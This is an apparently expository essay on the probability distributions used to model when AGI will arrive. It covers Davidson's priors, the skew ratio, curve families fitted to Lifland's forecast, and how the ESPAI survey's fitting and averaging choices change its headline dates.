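The hazard rate of the Lomax curve is a/(b+t), which falls with every year that passes without the milestone. No other prior for λ would make it rise, because a mixture of exponential curves never has a rising hazard, as Frank Proschan proved in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963). He was studying failures of the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. Failures on a single plane were consistent with a constant rate, but the rates differed between planes. The pooled records showed a falling hazard because the longer a system had run without a failure, the more likely it was to be one of the reliable ones.

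Years without AGI shift probability towards low values of λ, so the hazard can't rise over time. The hazard at time t is the mean of λ, given that AGI has not arrived by then. Its slope is minus the variance of λ at that time, and a variance can't be negative. This result comes from the assumption of a constant rate. Replacing the gamma prior with a less convenient one would therefore lose the easy update without allowing the hazard to rise.

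An analyst can check an expert's answers against this result before fitting anything. An exponential curve takes 6.6 times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10%, and 21.9 times as long to reach 90%. If the hazard falls, these ratios must be at least as large. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. Those ratios are 4 and 10, so no constant-rate model fits them, whatever the prior. Lifland's example forecast fails the check at its early end, where the ratio is 4.3. Anyone who gave these answers expects the hazard to rise for a while, perhaps because investment is growing or because some necessary steps are still missing.

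The framework is also poorly suited to expressing a belief that the milestone will almost certainly arrive before some limit. Davidson imagines someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 computing operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial and there is one virtual success, the model puts more than half of the probability below 10^23 and more than three quarters below 10^29. Because the distribution has a long tail, the rest of the probability has to be concentrated near the start. Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude for such a belief.

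### Counting effort instead of years

An analyst who wants a rising hazard can keep the constant rate and change the clock. Let E(t) be the number of trials completed by year t, where a trial is some amount of research or computing. The chance of waiting longer than t years becomes (b/(b+E(t)))^a, and the hazard per calendar year is

a × E′(t) / (b + E(t)),

where E′(t) is the number of trials per year. The hazard rises whenever the number of trials per year grows by a larger percentage than b + E(t) does. Updating is as easy as before, since the analyst just adds the failed trials to b.

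Davidson tries two such clocks. One counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far as a trial, and the other counts each 1% increase in the computing power, or compute, used for the largest AI system to date. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. For research, he also draws on an economic growth model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With the restriction on returns to research that the evidence supports, the level of technology in this model is proportional to a fixed power of total research. Each extra 1% of research then raises technology by the same percentage, and Davidson assumes that each such rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

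He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same forecast as it would with yearly trials. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so trials in AI come roughly 2.5 times as fast as in that field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 159 years, and the next 16 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about twice the 4.2% that yearly trials give.

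Davidson assumes that five doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of total research. He estimates that computing became 11 orders of magnitude cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and he lets spending on the largest system grow from a notional $1 to the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost. He expects computing to be another hundred times cheaper by 2036. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on the largest system reaches $100 million, and 13% if it reaches $100 billion. He also tries models that anchor the required compute to estimates for the human brain and for evolution, and in some of these he counts failures only from a very recent date. He gets 15% when he gives all the approaches equal weight.

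His final estimates combine the three clocks and reserve some probability for AGI being impossible. He sets the initial weights by intuition, then updates them on the failure to build AGI by 2020.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, for yearly trials | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
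| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start time | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Measuring time in research or compute instead of years raises the forecast, but it doesn't necessarily make the hazard rise over time. If the number of researchers grows at a steady 11% a year, total research eventually grows at that rate too, and each year contains the same number of trials. The calendar curve is then another Lomax curve, with b about 120 years instead of 299, and its hazard still falls every year. The hazard rises only if growth speeds up, as in the $100 billion case, where compute grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, up from an average of 0.28 between 1956 and 2020.

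Counting absolute researcher-years produces a rising hazard under steady growth. With one virtual success and 11% growth, the hazard climbs and then levels off at about 10% a year. Davidson rejects this measure of time because it would leave a forecaster just as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of growing effort and failure. That is a good reason to distrust the measure over a millennium, but a weaker one over the next two decades, when many experts seem to expect the hazard to rise.

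### Milestones with several parts

The hazard can also rise because a milestone requires several separate achievements. Suppose AGI has two independent parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success. Each part then had a 39% chance of completion by 2020 and has a 45% chance by 2036, so the chances of completing both are 15% and 20%. Given that at least one part was missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is (20 − 15)/(100 − 15), or 5.4% using unrounded figures. A one-part model with the same 25% chance of AGI over the first century gives 4.2%. With a hundred parts and the same first-century chance, Davidson gets 6.9%.

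In these models the yearly chance starts near zero, climbs for decades and then slowly declines, which is a more believable history of AI than one in which the chance was highest in 1956. Davidson also simulates a version in which the parts must be completed in order. With ten parts, its yearly chance overtakes that of the one-part model after about 50 years, and the two then stay within a factor of two of each other.

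The prior is not conjugate once AGI is divided into parts. Knowing that AGI hasn't arrived doesn't reveal which part is missing, so the posterior is no longer a set of separate beta distributions, and Davidson had to use simulation for the ordered version. The results also depend on the analyst claiming not to know how many parts remain. If she knows that every attempt at three of the parts has failed since 1956, and uses Laplace's rule for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8%. Because the model treats the parts as independent, the chance would be the same even if researchers had already completed 997 others. In real research, progress on some problems is surely evidence about the rest.

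An academic who reviewed the report thought it paid too little attention to such changes over time. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, a forecaster has to reset the parameters after each one, and a war or a government hostile to AI research would also change the chance of success. Davidson argues that, in general, the curve's shape matters less than the inputs. If the initial difficulty, the response to failure and the growth of effort stay the same, he expects another family to change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he admits the argument isn't conclusive. The argument assumes that nobody has grounds to single out 2020 to 2036 as an unusually likely or unlikely period. That is reasonable for someone who ignores what AI systems can do, but most experts who forecast AI take those capabilities into account.

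### Disputes over the starting point

In the forum discussion, a commenter defended the 50% first-year probability from Laplace's rule by pointing out that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic. Davidson doubted that they would have given 50% for the first year and over 90% for the first decade, and thought those numbers too high even if they had. But he accepted their optimism as some reason for a higher first-trial probability.

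The commenter also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. Davidson lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is highly ambitious, but people may know that it is ambitious only because 65 years of work haven't produced it. He answered that AGI would have counted as highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range, in which case the range is too low. Double counting is hard to avoid when someone chooses a prior after seeing the data, and using a conjugate prior doesn't prevent it.

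Davidson's best argument against Laplace's rule in Open Philanthropy's forum thread is about how it treats the chance that AGI is impossible. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and uses Laplace's rule for the other 80%, should be about 94% sure by 2020 that it is impossible. That leaves about a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. (Davidson reports 92% and 1.6%, but the formula gives the figures here.) If she lowers the probability of success in the first year from Laplace's 1/2 to 1/100, she is only 29% sure that AGI is impossible, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. The forecast rises because the lower starting probability makes 64 years of failure less surprising, and so weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

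Another commenter cited physicist J. Richard Gott's argument, which treats the present as a random moment in the lifetime of the thing being forecast. It leads to the same formula as the time-invariant rule, T/(T+t). The commenter added that there are many more people interested in AI timelines near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one should expect AGI within about one doubling. In effect, this measures time in observer-years instead of calendar years. It has the same drawback as counting absolute researcher-years, because the expected wait stays at one doubling however many doublings have passed.

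The reviewer who asked about breakthroughs also objected to summarising uncertainty in one probability, because a 50% chance of heads can describe either a coin known to be fair or a coin nobody has examined. A beta prior distinguishes these cases. If α and β are both 1,000, ten tails in a row hardly change the forecast for the next toss, but if both are 1, ten tails lower the chance of heads to 1/12. Publishing only the predictive probability hides this difference, so an analyst should also report the number of virtual successes.

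All these figures leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson excluded that evidence so that readers could start from his prior and then add it. In 2021 he thought it would lower the near-term chances, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. If the reader also assumes no AGI by the end of 2025, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. For anyone who accepts the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in 2026, the excluded evidence now greatly raises the near-term chances, and it matters far more than the choice between one virtual success and half of one.

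## Which standard curves can match a forecast with a long tail?

A constant but unknown rate leads to a Lomax curve, whose hazard can only fall. Lifland's 10% and 50% dates are too close together for a falling hazard, so matching them requires a different curve. The usual curves have at most two parameters, so each will miss at least one of Lifland's three dates unless it happens to fit all three.

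### What each formula assumes

| Family | Parameters | Tail | Hazard rate | Process that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | median | exponential | constant | the same chance every year |
| Gamma | shape a, scale | exponential | rises to a ceiling if a > 1, falls to a floor if a < 1 | a breakthroughs in sequence, each with the same constant rate |
| Weibull | shape k, scale | thinner than exponential if k > 1, heavier if k < 1 | rises if k > 1, falls if k < 1 | the first success among many independent attempts |
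| Lognormal | median, spread σ | heavier than exponential, thinner than a power law | rises, then falls | a wait that is the product of many independent factors |
| Log-logistic | median, shape k | power law | rises, then falls if k > 1; otherwise only falls | a Weibull process whose overall speed is unknown |
| Fréchet | shape α, scale | power law | rises, then falls | the slowest of many necessary parts, each with a power-law wait |
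| Lomax | shape a, scale b | power law | only falls | a constant rate of unknown size |

One could justify a family of curves for AI dates by showing that AI research resembles one of the processes in the last column. All of these processes are simplifications, and some fit long-tailed beliefs badly. Suppose a milestone needs three breakthroughs in a row, each with the same known rate. The wait then follows a gamma curve with a = 3 (statisticians call the whole-number cases *Erlang* distributions). The wait to reach 50% is 2.4 times the wait to reach 10%, and the wait to reach 90% is only twice the wait to reach 50%. In Lifland's forecast, counted from the start of 2026, the same two ratios are 4.3 and 9.1. A known number of steps at a known speed makes the date more predictable, so a forecaster whose forecast has a long tail must be unsure of the number or the speed.

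If many teams try different routes to a milestone and any one of them can succeed, the wait ends when the fastest team succeeds, and under fairly general conditions it approximately follows a Weibull distribution. If the milestone needs many parts and researchers work on all of them at once, the wait ends when the slowest part is finished. It then approximately follows a Fréchet distribution, but only if the wait for each part has a power-law tail, so an analyst who uses this process to justify a heavy tail has already assumed one.

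A lognormal suits a forecaster who thinks in multiples. She might estimate the wait as the number of doublings still needed, times the months per doubling, times an allowance for delays. With many such factors, and none much more uncertain than the rest, the product is roughly lognormal. With three factors, the result depends on the shape of each. The log-logistic has a simpler formula. The chance of waiting longer than t years is

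S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)^k),

where m is the median. It results from multiplying a Weibull hazard by an unknown constant with an exponential prior, much as the Lomax results from an unknown constant rate. When k = 1, it is the Lomax curve with a = 1.

### Advice from a forum

In the forum thread *What’s a good probability distribution family*, someone asked which distribution to use for AGI timelines. One participant pointed to the gamma because AI Impacts had used it. Another described a personal forecast with a median around 2030, a slightly earlier peak and a long tail. The exponential and the Lomax can't match this forecast because they peak at the start, but every other curve in the table can for some parameter values.

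The fullest answer called the lognormal a good first guess but said its tails are "too small (at both ends)". It proposed the Erlang, the Fréchet and the log-logistic as alternatives, each with a more general version that has an extra parameter. It named a process that would produce each of the first two curves, but recommended the log-logistic only for its heavier tails. It gave no evidence that anyone's beliefs about AGI have such tails.

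The same participant guessed that the choice matters little. They thought the best possible forecast, built from separate beliefs about hardware, economics and algorithms, would probably beat a simple formula by only 1 to 2 bits. Each *bit* is a doubling of the probability that a forecast gives to the actual outcome, so the best forecast would give that outcome two to four times as much probability as the formula does.

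Another participant expected a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040, reasoning that the risk is proportional to the available compute, which grows exponentially. If "risk" means the hazard rate, this gives a *Gompertz* curve, whose tail is thinner than any in the table. If compute doubles every two years, the curve takes about five and a half years to go from 10% to 50% and about the same to go from 50% to 99%, which is close to the participant's five-year gaps.

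The participant said the coefficient linking compute to risk was unknown. If it were a thousand times smaller, every date would be twenty years later. Another commenter objected that a forecaster should also be very unsure of the growth rate, and so should average over many such curves, which would be very unlikely to give 99% by 2040. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how much the forecasters knew, which a formula for the hazard could not settle.

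### Two dates in, one date out

The example forecast is a fairly hard test for these curves. AI Futures Project's post of 31 December 2025 did not name the milestone for Lifland's three dates, but it is almost certainly the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project later clarified that his median for that milestone was about a year and a half later than the model's, which matches his move from late 2030 to mid-2032. The dates can't refer to AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, because his median for that was January 2035.

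He has since revised the forecast more than once. By April 2026, his median was mid-2030, as Kokotajlo and colleagues reported. By August it was January 2030, with 10% by June 2027 and 90% by October 2070, in the update by Lifland and colleagues. (The August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.)

The December forecast gives a 10% chance within 1.5 years of the start of 2026, 50% within 6.5 years and 90% within 59 years. Fitting each curve to two of these points shows what its formula implies for the third. The middle columns below use the curve through the 10% and 50% points, and the last column uses the curve through the 50% and 90% points.

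| Family | 90% date | Chance after 2085 | Chance before mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's forecast | 2085 | 10% | 10% |
| Weibull | 2042 | 1 in 130,000 | 27% |
| Gamma | 2043 | 1 in 6,500 | 30% |
| Lognormal | 2054 | 2.7% | 20% |
| Log-logistic | 2054 | 3.5% | 19% |
| Fréchet | 2090 | 10.8% | 9% |
| Lomax | no fit | no fit | 19% |

When fitted to the early dates, the gamma and the Weibull leave almost no probability in the late tail. The gamma cuts Lifland's probability of a wait beyond 2085 by a factor of about 650. To keep the late tail, the gamma needs a shape parameter of 0.36, which makes the hazard infinite at the start. The curve then puts 11% of the probability in January 2026 alone, more than Lifland gave the first eighteen months. This high early probability has no basis in his forecast and results only from stretching the gamma to cover such a wide range of dates.

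The lognormal and the log-logistic both reach 90% in 2054 because they are symmetric in log time, which means the wait grows by the same factor from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. The wait is 1.5 years at 10% and 6.5 years at 50%, a factor of 4.33, so at 90% it is 4.33 times 6.5, or 28 years. Any family with this symmetry gives the same date, however heavy its tails.

That makes the forum's advice less useful for this forecast. With both curves fixed to the first two dates, replacing the lognormal with the log-logistic moves the 99% date from 2119 to 2165 and raises the chance of arrival in the first half of 2026 from 1.2% to 2.1%. Both tails get heavier, but Lifland's forecast has a heavier tail than the lognormal only at the late end. A lognormal that matches his forecast at 2085 already gives twice his probability for the period before mid-2027.

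The Lomax has a similar problem. Its shape parameter a is 0.99 when the curve passes through the last two dates. The log-logistic through the same points has a shape parameter k of almost exactly 1, so the two curves are nearly identical, and both put about 19% of the probability before mid-2027.

The Fréchet comes surprisingly close. With his median and α = 0.84, it puts 9.3% of its probability before mid-2027 and 10.3% after 2085. These errors are negligible given how round his numbers are. Its hazard peaks at about 14% a year around the start of 2028, then falls to 5% by 2040 and about 1.3% by 2085. This rise and fall has some support from outside the fit. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project attributed the forecast's long right tail partly to slower growth in compute and human labour later on, which would lower the hazard in later decades.

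The Fréchet's distortions are in the ranges where Lifland gave no numbers. It puts only about 0.25% probability on the first half of 2026, and about 1% on a wait of more than a thousand years. Its mean is infinite, as for any Fréchet with α of 1 or less. An analyst can't tell from Lifland's three dates how much of this he would accept.

These errors also provide a rough check on the forum's guess about bits. If Lifland's probabilities for the four periods separated by his three dates are right, the gamma through his first two dates would lose 0.8 bits on average, and the corresponding lognormal 0.09. The gamma's average loss is modest because the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving before 2085, in which case the missing tail does not matter. If the milestone arrives later, the gamma loses more than nine bits.

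### How lopsided is the forecast?

An analyst can predict most of these misfits from a single number, here called the *skew ratio*:

R = ln(t90/t50) / ln(t50/t10),

where t10, t50 and t90 are the waits until the three probabilities. R is 1 when the forecast is symmetric in log time, and above 1 when the late dates are more stretched out than the early ones. For the example forecast it is 1.5.

The Weibull, lognormal, log-logistic and Fréchet each have one parameter that multiplies every wait by a constant and another that raises every wait to a power. On a logarithmic scale, these operations shift the curve and stretch it evenly, so they change the median and the spread but not R. The analyst fixes R by choosing the family. It is 0.64 for every Weibull (including the exponential, which is a Weibull with k = 1), exactly 1 for every lognormal and log-logistic, and 1.57 for every Fréchet. The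 Fréchet fits because its R is close to Lifland's 1.5.

The gamma is slightly more flexible because its shape parameter affects R. But R stays between 0.37 and 1, so no gamma can match a forecast that is more stretched out at the late end. The Lomax covers a much wider range, from 0.64 to 2.74, but its one shape parameter, a, also controls the spread. A Lomax with R = 1.5 has an a of about 0.42 and takes nearly 15 times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10%, compared with 4.3 times as long for Lifland's forecast.

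Other forecasts have quite different skew ratios. The August update by Lifland and colleagues gives three people's dates for the same milestone, all conditional on maximum speed. In the table below, their waits run from the date of the post, 16 August 2026, to the middle of each stated month. The ESPAI rows use the 2023 survey's median answers, in years from the survey.

| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% | R | Closest family with a fixed R |
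|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, FAOL | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years | 0.64 | Weibull |
| ESPAI, HLMI | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 0.66 | Weibull |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 1.0 | lognormal or log-logistic |
| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 1.3 | Fréchet |
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 | 1.5 | Fréchet |
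| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 1.8 | Fréchet |

The lognormal fits Kokotajlo's forecast closely. A curve through his first two dates reaches 90% in about May 2030, one month later than he said. The same method applied to Lifland's August forecast leaves only 1% of the probability after October 2070, where he left 10%. These forecasters are close colleagues who work on the same model and published on the same day, yet their forecasts don't share a family of curves.

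The gamma also seems to fit ESPAI's median answers better than Lifland's forecast. A gamma curve drawn through the 10% and 50% points for HLMI reaches 90% after about 52 years, compared with 50 years in the answers. A bad fit to a very lopsided forecast therefore doesn't rule out the gamma for other forecasts. An analyst can find the bad cases before fitting any curves by computing R for each respondent.

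The skew ratio also depends on the date from which the waits are measured. Measuring Lifland's December forecast from mid-2025 instead of the start of 2026 makes the waits 2, 7 and 59.5 years and raises R to 1.7. The date of the forecast is the natural starting point for a milestone that has not yet arrived, though others are possible.

### Adding a third parameter

The forecast has three points, so the obvious remedy is a curve with three parameters. The usual candidate is the *generalised gamma*, the distribution of a gamma-distributed wait raised to a power. It includes the exponential, gamma and Weibull as special cases, and approaches the lognormal as its shape parameter grows.

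Adamczewski tried fitting the generalised gamma to the ESPAI answers and concluded from many attempts that it can't match three arbitrary points. He had no proof and asked readers to send one. The skew ratio R suggests why he was right. Rescaling the wait or raising it to a positive power leaves R unchanged, so only the original gamma's shape can alter R, and it keeps R between 0.37 and 1. Any generalised gamma through Lifland's first two dates therefore reaches 90% no later than the lognormal does, in early 2054. The extra parameter makes the family more flexible but can't give it the longer tail this forecast needs.

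Some versions of the generalised gamma formula also allow negative powers. A negative power reflects the curve on the logarithmic scale, replaces R with 1/R and makes the Fréchet another special case. With a gamma shape of about 1.2 and a suitable negative power, the curve passes through all three of Lifland's dates. Standard software may not allow negative powers, so it is worth checking this before blaming the forecast for a poor fit.

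The forum answer's more general log-logistic, the *Singh–Maddala* distribution, also works here:

S(t) = (1 + (t/s)^k)^(−a).

Setting a to 1 gives the log-logistic, and setting k to 1 gives the Lomax. Because a and k are separate, the analyst can use a to set R and k to set the spread. Matching Lifland's dates requires a = 0.42, k = 1.84 and s = 2.96 years. The distribution comes from a Weibull with a gamma prior over its overall speed. The Weibull's hazard rises over time because k is above 1. Uncertainty about the speed produces the long tail, as it does for the Lomax, while the rising hazard keeps the early probability low.

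Another way to add a parameter is to let the lognormal start at a date other than the present. It fits exactly if it starts after

c = (t10 × t90 − t50²) / (t10 + t90 − 2 × t50)

years. For the December forecast, c is 0.97 years, so the curve starts in late December 2026. From there the waits to 10%, 50% and 90% are 0.53, 5.53 and 58.03 years, each 10.5 times the one before. The fit is perfect, but it makes an Automated Coder impossible for almost the whole of 2026, which Lifland never said. For ESPAI's HLMI medians, c is −10, so the curve starts ten years before the survey and implies a 2% chance that HLMI had already arrived when the researchers answered.

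None of these three-parameter families can match every forecast. For example, a forecaster might give 10, 20 and 25 years because she expects slow progress at first but sees no obstacle that could last beyond a generation. Her R is 0.32, which is too low for the generalised gamma or the Singh–Maddala. The shifted lognormal can't match her forecast either, because its gap after the median is always longer than the gap before it, and hers are 5 and 10 years. Adamczewski says he knows of no three-parameter family that can fit every set of three points, and he used interpolated curves instead.

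Even when two families fit a forecast exactly, the analyst has to choose between them. The Singh–Maddala curve and the shifted lognormal both pass through Lifland's three dates for an Automated Coder. They give similar probabilities of one arriving by the start of 2040 (70% and 68%), but very different probabilities for the end of 2026 (5% and 0.2%). Asking Lifland for his probability for the coming year would have helped more in choosing between these curves than any argument about which process AI research resembles.

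## How much did the choice of curve change published survey results?

The headline dates from ESPAI's first three rounds all come from gamma fits, but a better curve would have left them almost unchanged. The dates depend far more on how analysts combine respondents' forecasts and on which milestone they report. The gamma fit does badly distort some respondents' answers, and a gamma curve can't reproduce a forecast as lopsided as Lifland's.

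### From three answers to a published date

Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the 2022 and 2023 rounds. They first dropped about 8% of the 2023 answers about milestones, mostly because these were incomplete or gave a chance of arrival that fell over time. They treated waits entered as numbers between 2000 and 3000 as calendar years, and recorded "never" as 100 million years. Then they fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, so the combined probability for 2040 is the mean of every respondent's fitted probability for 2040. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI (1,714 answers) and in 2116 for FAOL (774 answers).

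Since a gamma usually misses at least one of the three points, the analyst needs a rule for choosing among the misses. Such a rule is called a *loss function*. According to Adamczewski, the earlier analyses minimised the squared error in probability,

L = Σ (p − q)²,

where p is the respondent's probability for a year, q is the curve's probability for the same year, and the sum runs over the three points.

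### What least squares gives up

Adamczewski ranked the fits for people who had given dates and plotted examples from the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. Further down the ranking, the curves increasingly matched two points well and missed the third badly. The worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% point. One respondent had put the 90% point at 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gave a 99.98% probability by then. The fit had changed odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777. From an informal comparison, he judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of responses.

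This happens because squared error puts a low limit on the penalty for a curve that runs too close to 0% or 100%. A curve that overshoots a 90% point can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, so the penalty never exceeds 0.01. If a gamma can't match all three points, the smallest total error often comes from overshooting the 90% point. The same limit applies at the 10% point when the curve is too low.

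Adamczewski recommends the *log loss* instead:

L = −Σ [p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)].

As q approaches 100%, ln(1 − q) falls toward negative infinity, so the penalty for false certainty grows without limit. The table compares the penalties at a point where the respondent said 90%. The last column subtracts the log loss of a perfect fit, which isn't zero.

| Curve's probability | Squared error | Extra log loss |
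|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 99.98% | 0.0100 | 0.53 |

Going from 99% to 99.98% hardly changes the squared error but almost quadruples the extra log loss.

Lifland's example shows how each rule would change a single person's forecast. The least-squares gamma passes through his first two dates and so loses almost all of his late tail. The gamma with the smallest log loss gives about 17% by mid-2027, 39% by mid-2032 and 92% by 2085. It keeps most of his tail but moves his median four years later, to 2036. Log loss spreads the error more sensibly but doesn't remove it, and an analyst who cared only about the median could reasonably prefer least squares.

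With least squares, an answer of "never" can also have no effect on the fitted curve. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 100, and says that the chance will never reach 90%. The analyst enters 100 million years for the last answer, but the fitted curve still reaches 90% in about 300 years.

### Why the averages barely moved

After finding these errors, Adamczewski refitted the survey with log loss, with other standard families such as the Weibull and the generalised gamma, and with his own interpolating curves, which match all three points exactly. None of these refits changed the combined curves much, which he found somewhat surprising. He suggests this is because most of the individual fits were already acceptable, though he says he still doesn't fully understand the result.

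The explanation is plausible but limited. In the 2016 round, the median FAOL answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) were 50, 100 and 200 years. A gamma through the first two gives about 95% at 200 years instead of 90%, which is wrong but not far off. Adamczewski also looked at the errors across respondents and found that several of the error distributions were clearly biased, but in most cases about 80% of the errors were quite close to zero.

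Taking the arithmetic mean also hides the worst fits. A 777-fold error in the odds adds only ten percentage points to one respondent's probability, and the mean is calculated in percentage points. If 15% of respondents all had an error of that size in the same year and the same direction, the combined probability would move by 1.5 points. A curve can be further off between the years a respondent named. Squared error and the arithmetic mean both give almost no weight to the difference between 99% and 99.98%, so the errors that fitting by squared error allows there mostly disappear when the probabilities are averaged.

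The raw answers allow a rough check of how much the curve mattered. People who gave probabilities for HLMI averaged 18.3% within 10 years, 34.7% within 20 and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between the last two averages reaches 50% after about 35 years, compared with 34 in the gamma analysis by Sandkühler and colleagues. Any family of curves that matched every answer would give the same averages at 10, 20 and 40 years, so the choice of family could only change results between those years or after 40.

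Disagreement between respondents also matters much more than the shape of each person's curve. Suppose everyone who gave dates were certain that HLMI would arrive in the year of their 50% answer. That is unrealistic, but the average would still reach 50% after 20 years, because half of these respondents named a year within the next 20. The published analysis reaches 50% after 17 years. If removing all individual uncertainty moves the middle of the forecast by only three years, replacing a gamma with a Weibull isn't likely to move it much.

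The choice of curve is a bigger concern for FAOL. People who gave probabilities for it averaged only 25% at 50 years, the last year in the question, so any later date for that half of the sample is extrapolated. A gamma through the median answers for 20 and 50 years (2% and 10%) reaches 50% after about 158 years and 80% after about 282. A lognormal through the same two points takes about 229 and 621 years, and both curves are close to zero at ten years. Adamczewski reports that changing the family had no dramatic effect in any of his many variations, but neither of the alternative standard families he names has a power-law tail. His result is therefore stronger evidence about dates in the next few decades than about the far tail.

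### How short tails average into a long one

The combined forecasts have long tails even though every gamma has a thin one. If two respondents have exponential curves with median waits of 10 and 100 years, the average of the two curves reaches 50% after 26 years. After 200 years, it leaves a 12.5% chance that the milestone hasn't arrived, almost all of it from the curve with the 100-year median. A single exponential with a median of 26 years would leave 0.5%.

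Averaging respondents' curves can make the tail look heavy for the same reason that a constant but unknown rate produces the Lomax curve, with differences between people in place of one person's uncertainty. With two respondents, the average's tail eventually falls as fast as the slower one's curve, but with hundreds of respondents whose medians range from years to centuries, the average can look heavy-tailed for a very long time.

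As a result, the published curves fall well outside the gamma family. When the skew ratio is calculated from the 20% and 80% dates instead of the 10% and 90% dates, it is about 1.2 for the combined HLMI forecast and 2 for FAOL, while no single gamma can exceed 1. Much of the length of these tails comes from the minority of researchers with the latest dates, so the tails don't show that a typical researcher's belief is long-tailed.

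### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean of the curves is the forecast of someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's curve. Adamczewski instead takes the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year. If five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some early year, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. If the same five give 20%, 90%, 97%, 99% and 100% for a later year, the mean is about 81% and the median is 97%. For every milestone he plotted, the median curve started below the mean and eventually overtook it, so it was the more confident of the two.

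Respondents disagree so much about FAOL that the two averages describe quite different things. In 2040 and 2060, most fitted curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. By 2080 and 2100, there is one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI probabilities are skewed the same way, but less strongly, and don't form two clusters.

He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He believed this was a theorem but had no proof. The proof is short for an odd number of strictly rising curves. The median probability for a year is at least 30%, for example, exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 30% by that year. This happens exactly when more than half have reached their 30% date by that year, which means the median 30% date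 is no later than that year.

The mean doesn't have this property, and averaging years is not useful here anyway because a few extreme answers dominate the result. Four answers of "never" among roughly 850 respondents, each recorded as 100 million years, would account for nearly all of the 457,000-year mean for the 90% date of HLMI.

Some forecasters recommend the *geometric mean of odds*. The analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of n respondents together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives extreme forecasts more weight than the arithmetic mean does. In Adamczewski's example, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and lowering the 1% to 0.1% reduces it only to 5.05%. The same change reduces the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

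The method fails on the ESPAI data. A single respondent at 0% makes the product zero, so the combined forecast is 0% regardless of the other responses. A single respondent at 100% makes it 100%, and the result is undefined if both occur. For almost any year, many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Computer arithmetic adds a bias, because standard number formats can store a probability of 10^−18 but round 1 − 10^−18 to exactly 1. More precise arithmetic would fix the rounding, but not the 0% and 100% answers that many respondents typed themselves.

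An analyst can replace the extremes with milder values (*winsorising*), but the result then depends on the cut-off. If half the respondents say 0% and half say 50%, the combined forecast is 9% when the zeros are replaced with 1%, and 3% when they are replaced with 0.1%. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when the cut-offs are 10% and 90%. He considers that an extreme degree of distrust, given that respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

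### Tasks, occupations and three headline curves

The choice between tasks and occupations moves the 50% date more than anything else in the analysis. In the 2023 round, the date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. By comparison, the two question formats gave combined 50% dates for HLMI that were 17 and 34 years away, a difference of 17 years, and a year of AI progress between the 2022 and 2023 rounds brought the HLMI date forward by 13 years.

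Adamczewski pools the two milestones with equal weight, resampling the FAOL answers because fewer people gave them. His comparison with the earlier method gives these dates:

| Milestone | Curve for each person | Combined by | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | interpolated | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI | gamma, least squares | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
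| FAOL | gamma, least squares | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(His 2110 for FAOL is six years earlier than the published 2116, although it nominally uses the same method.)

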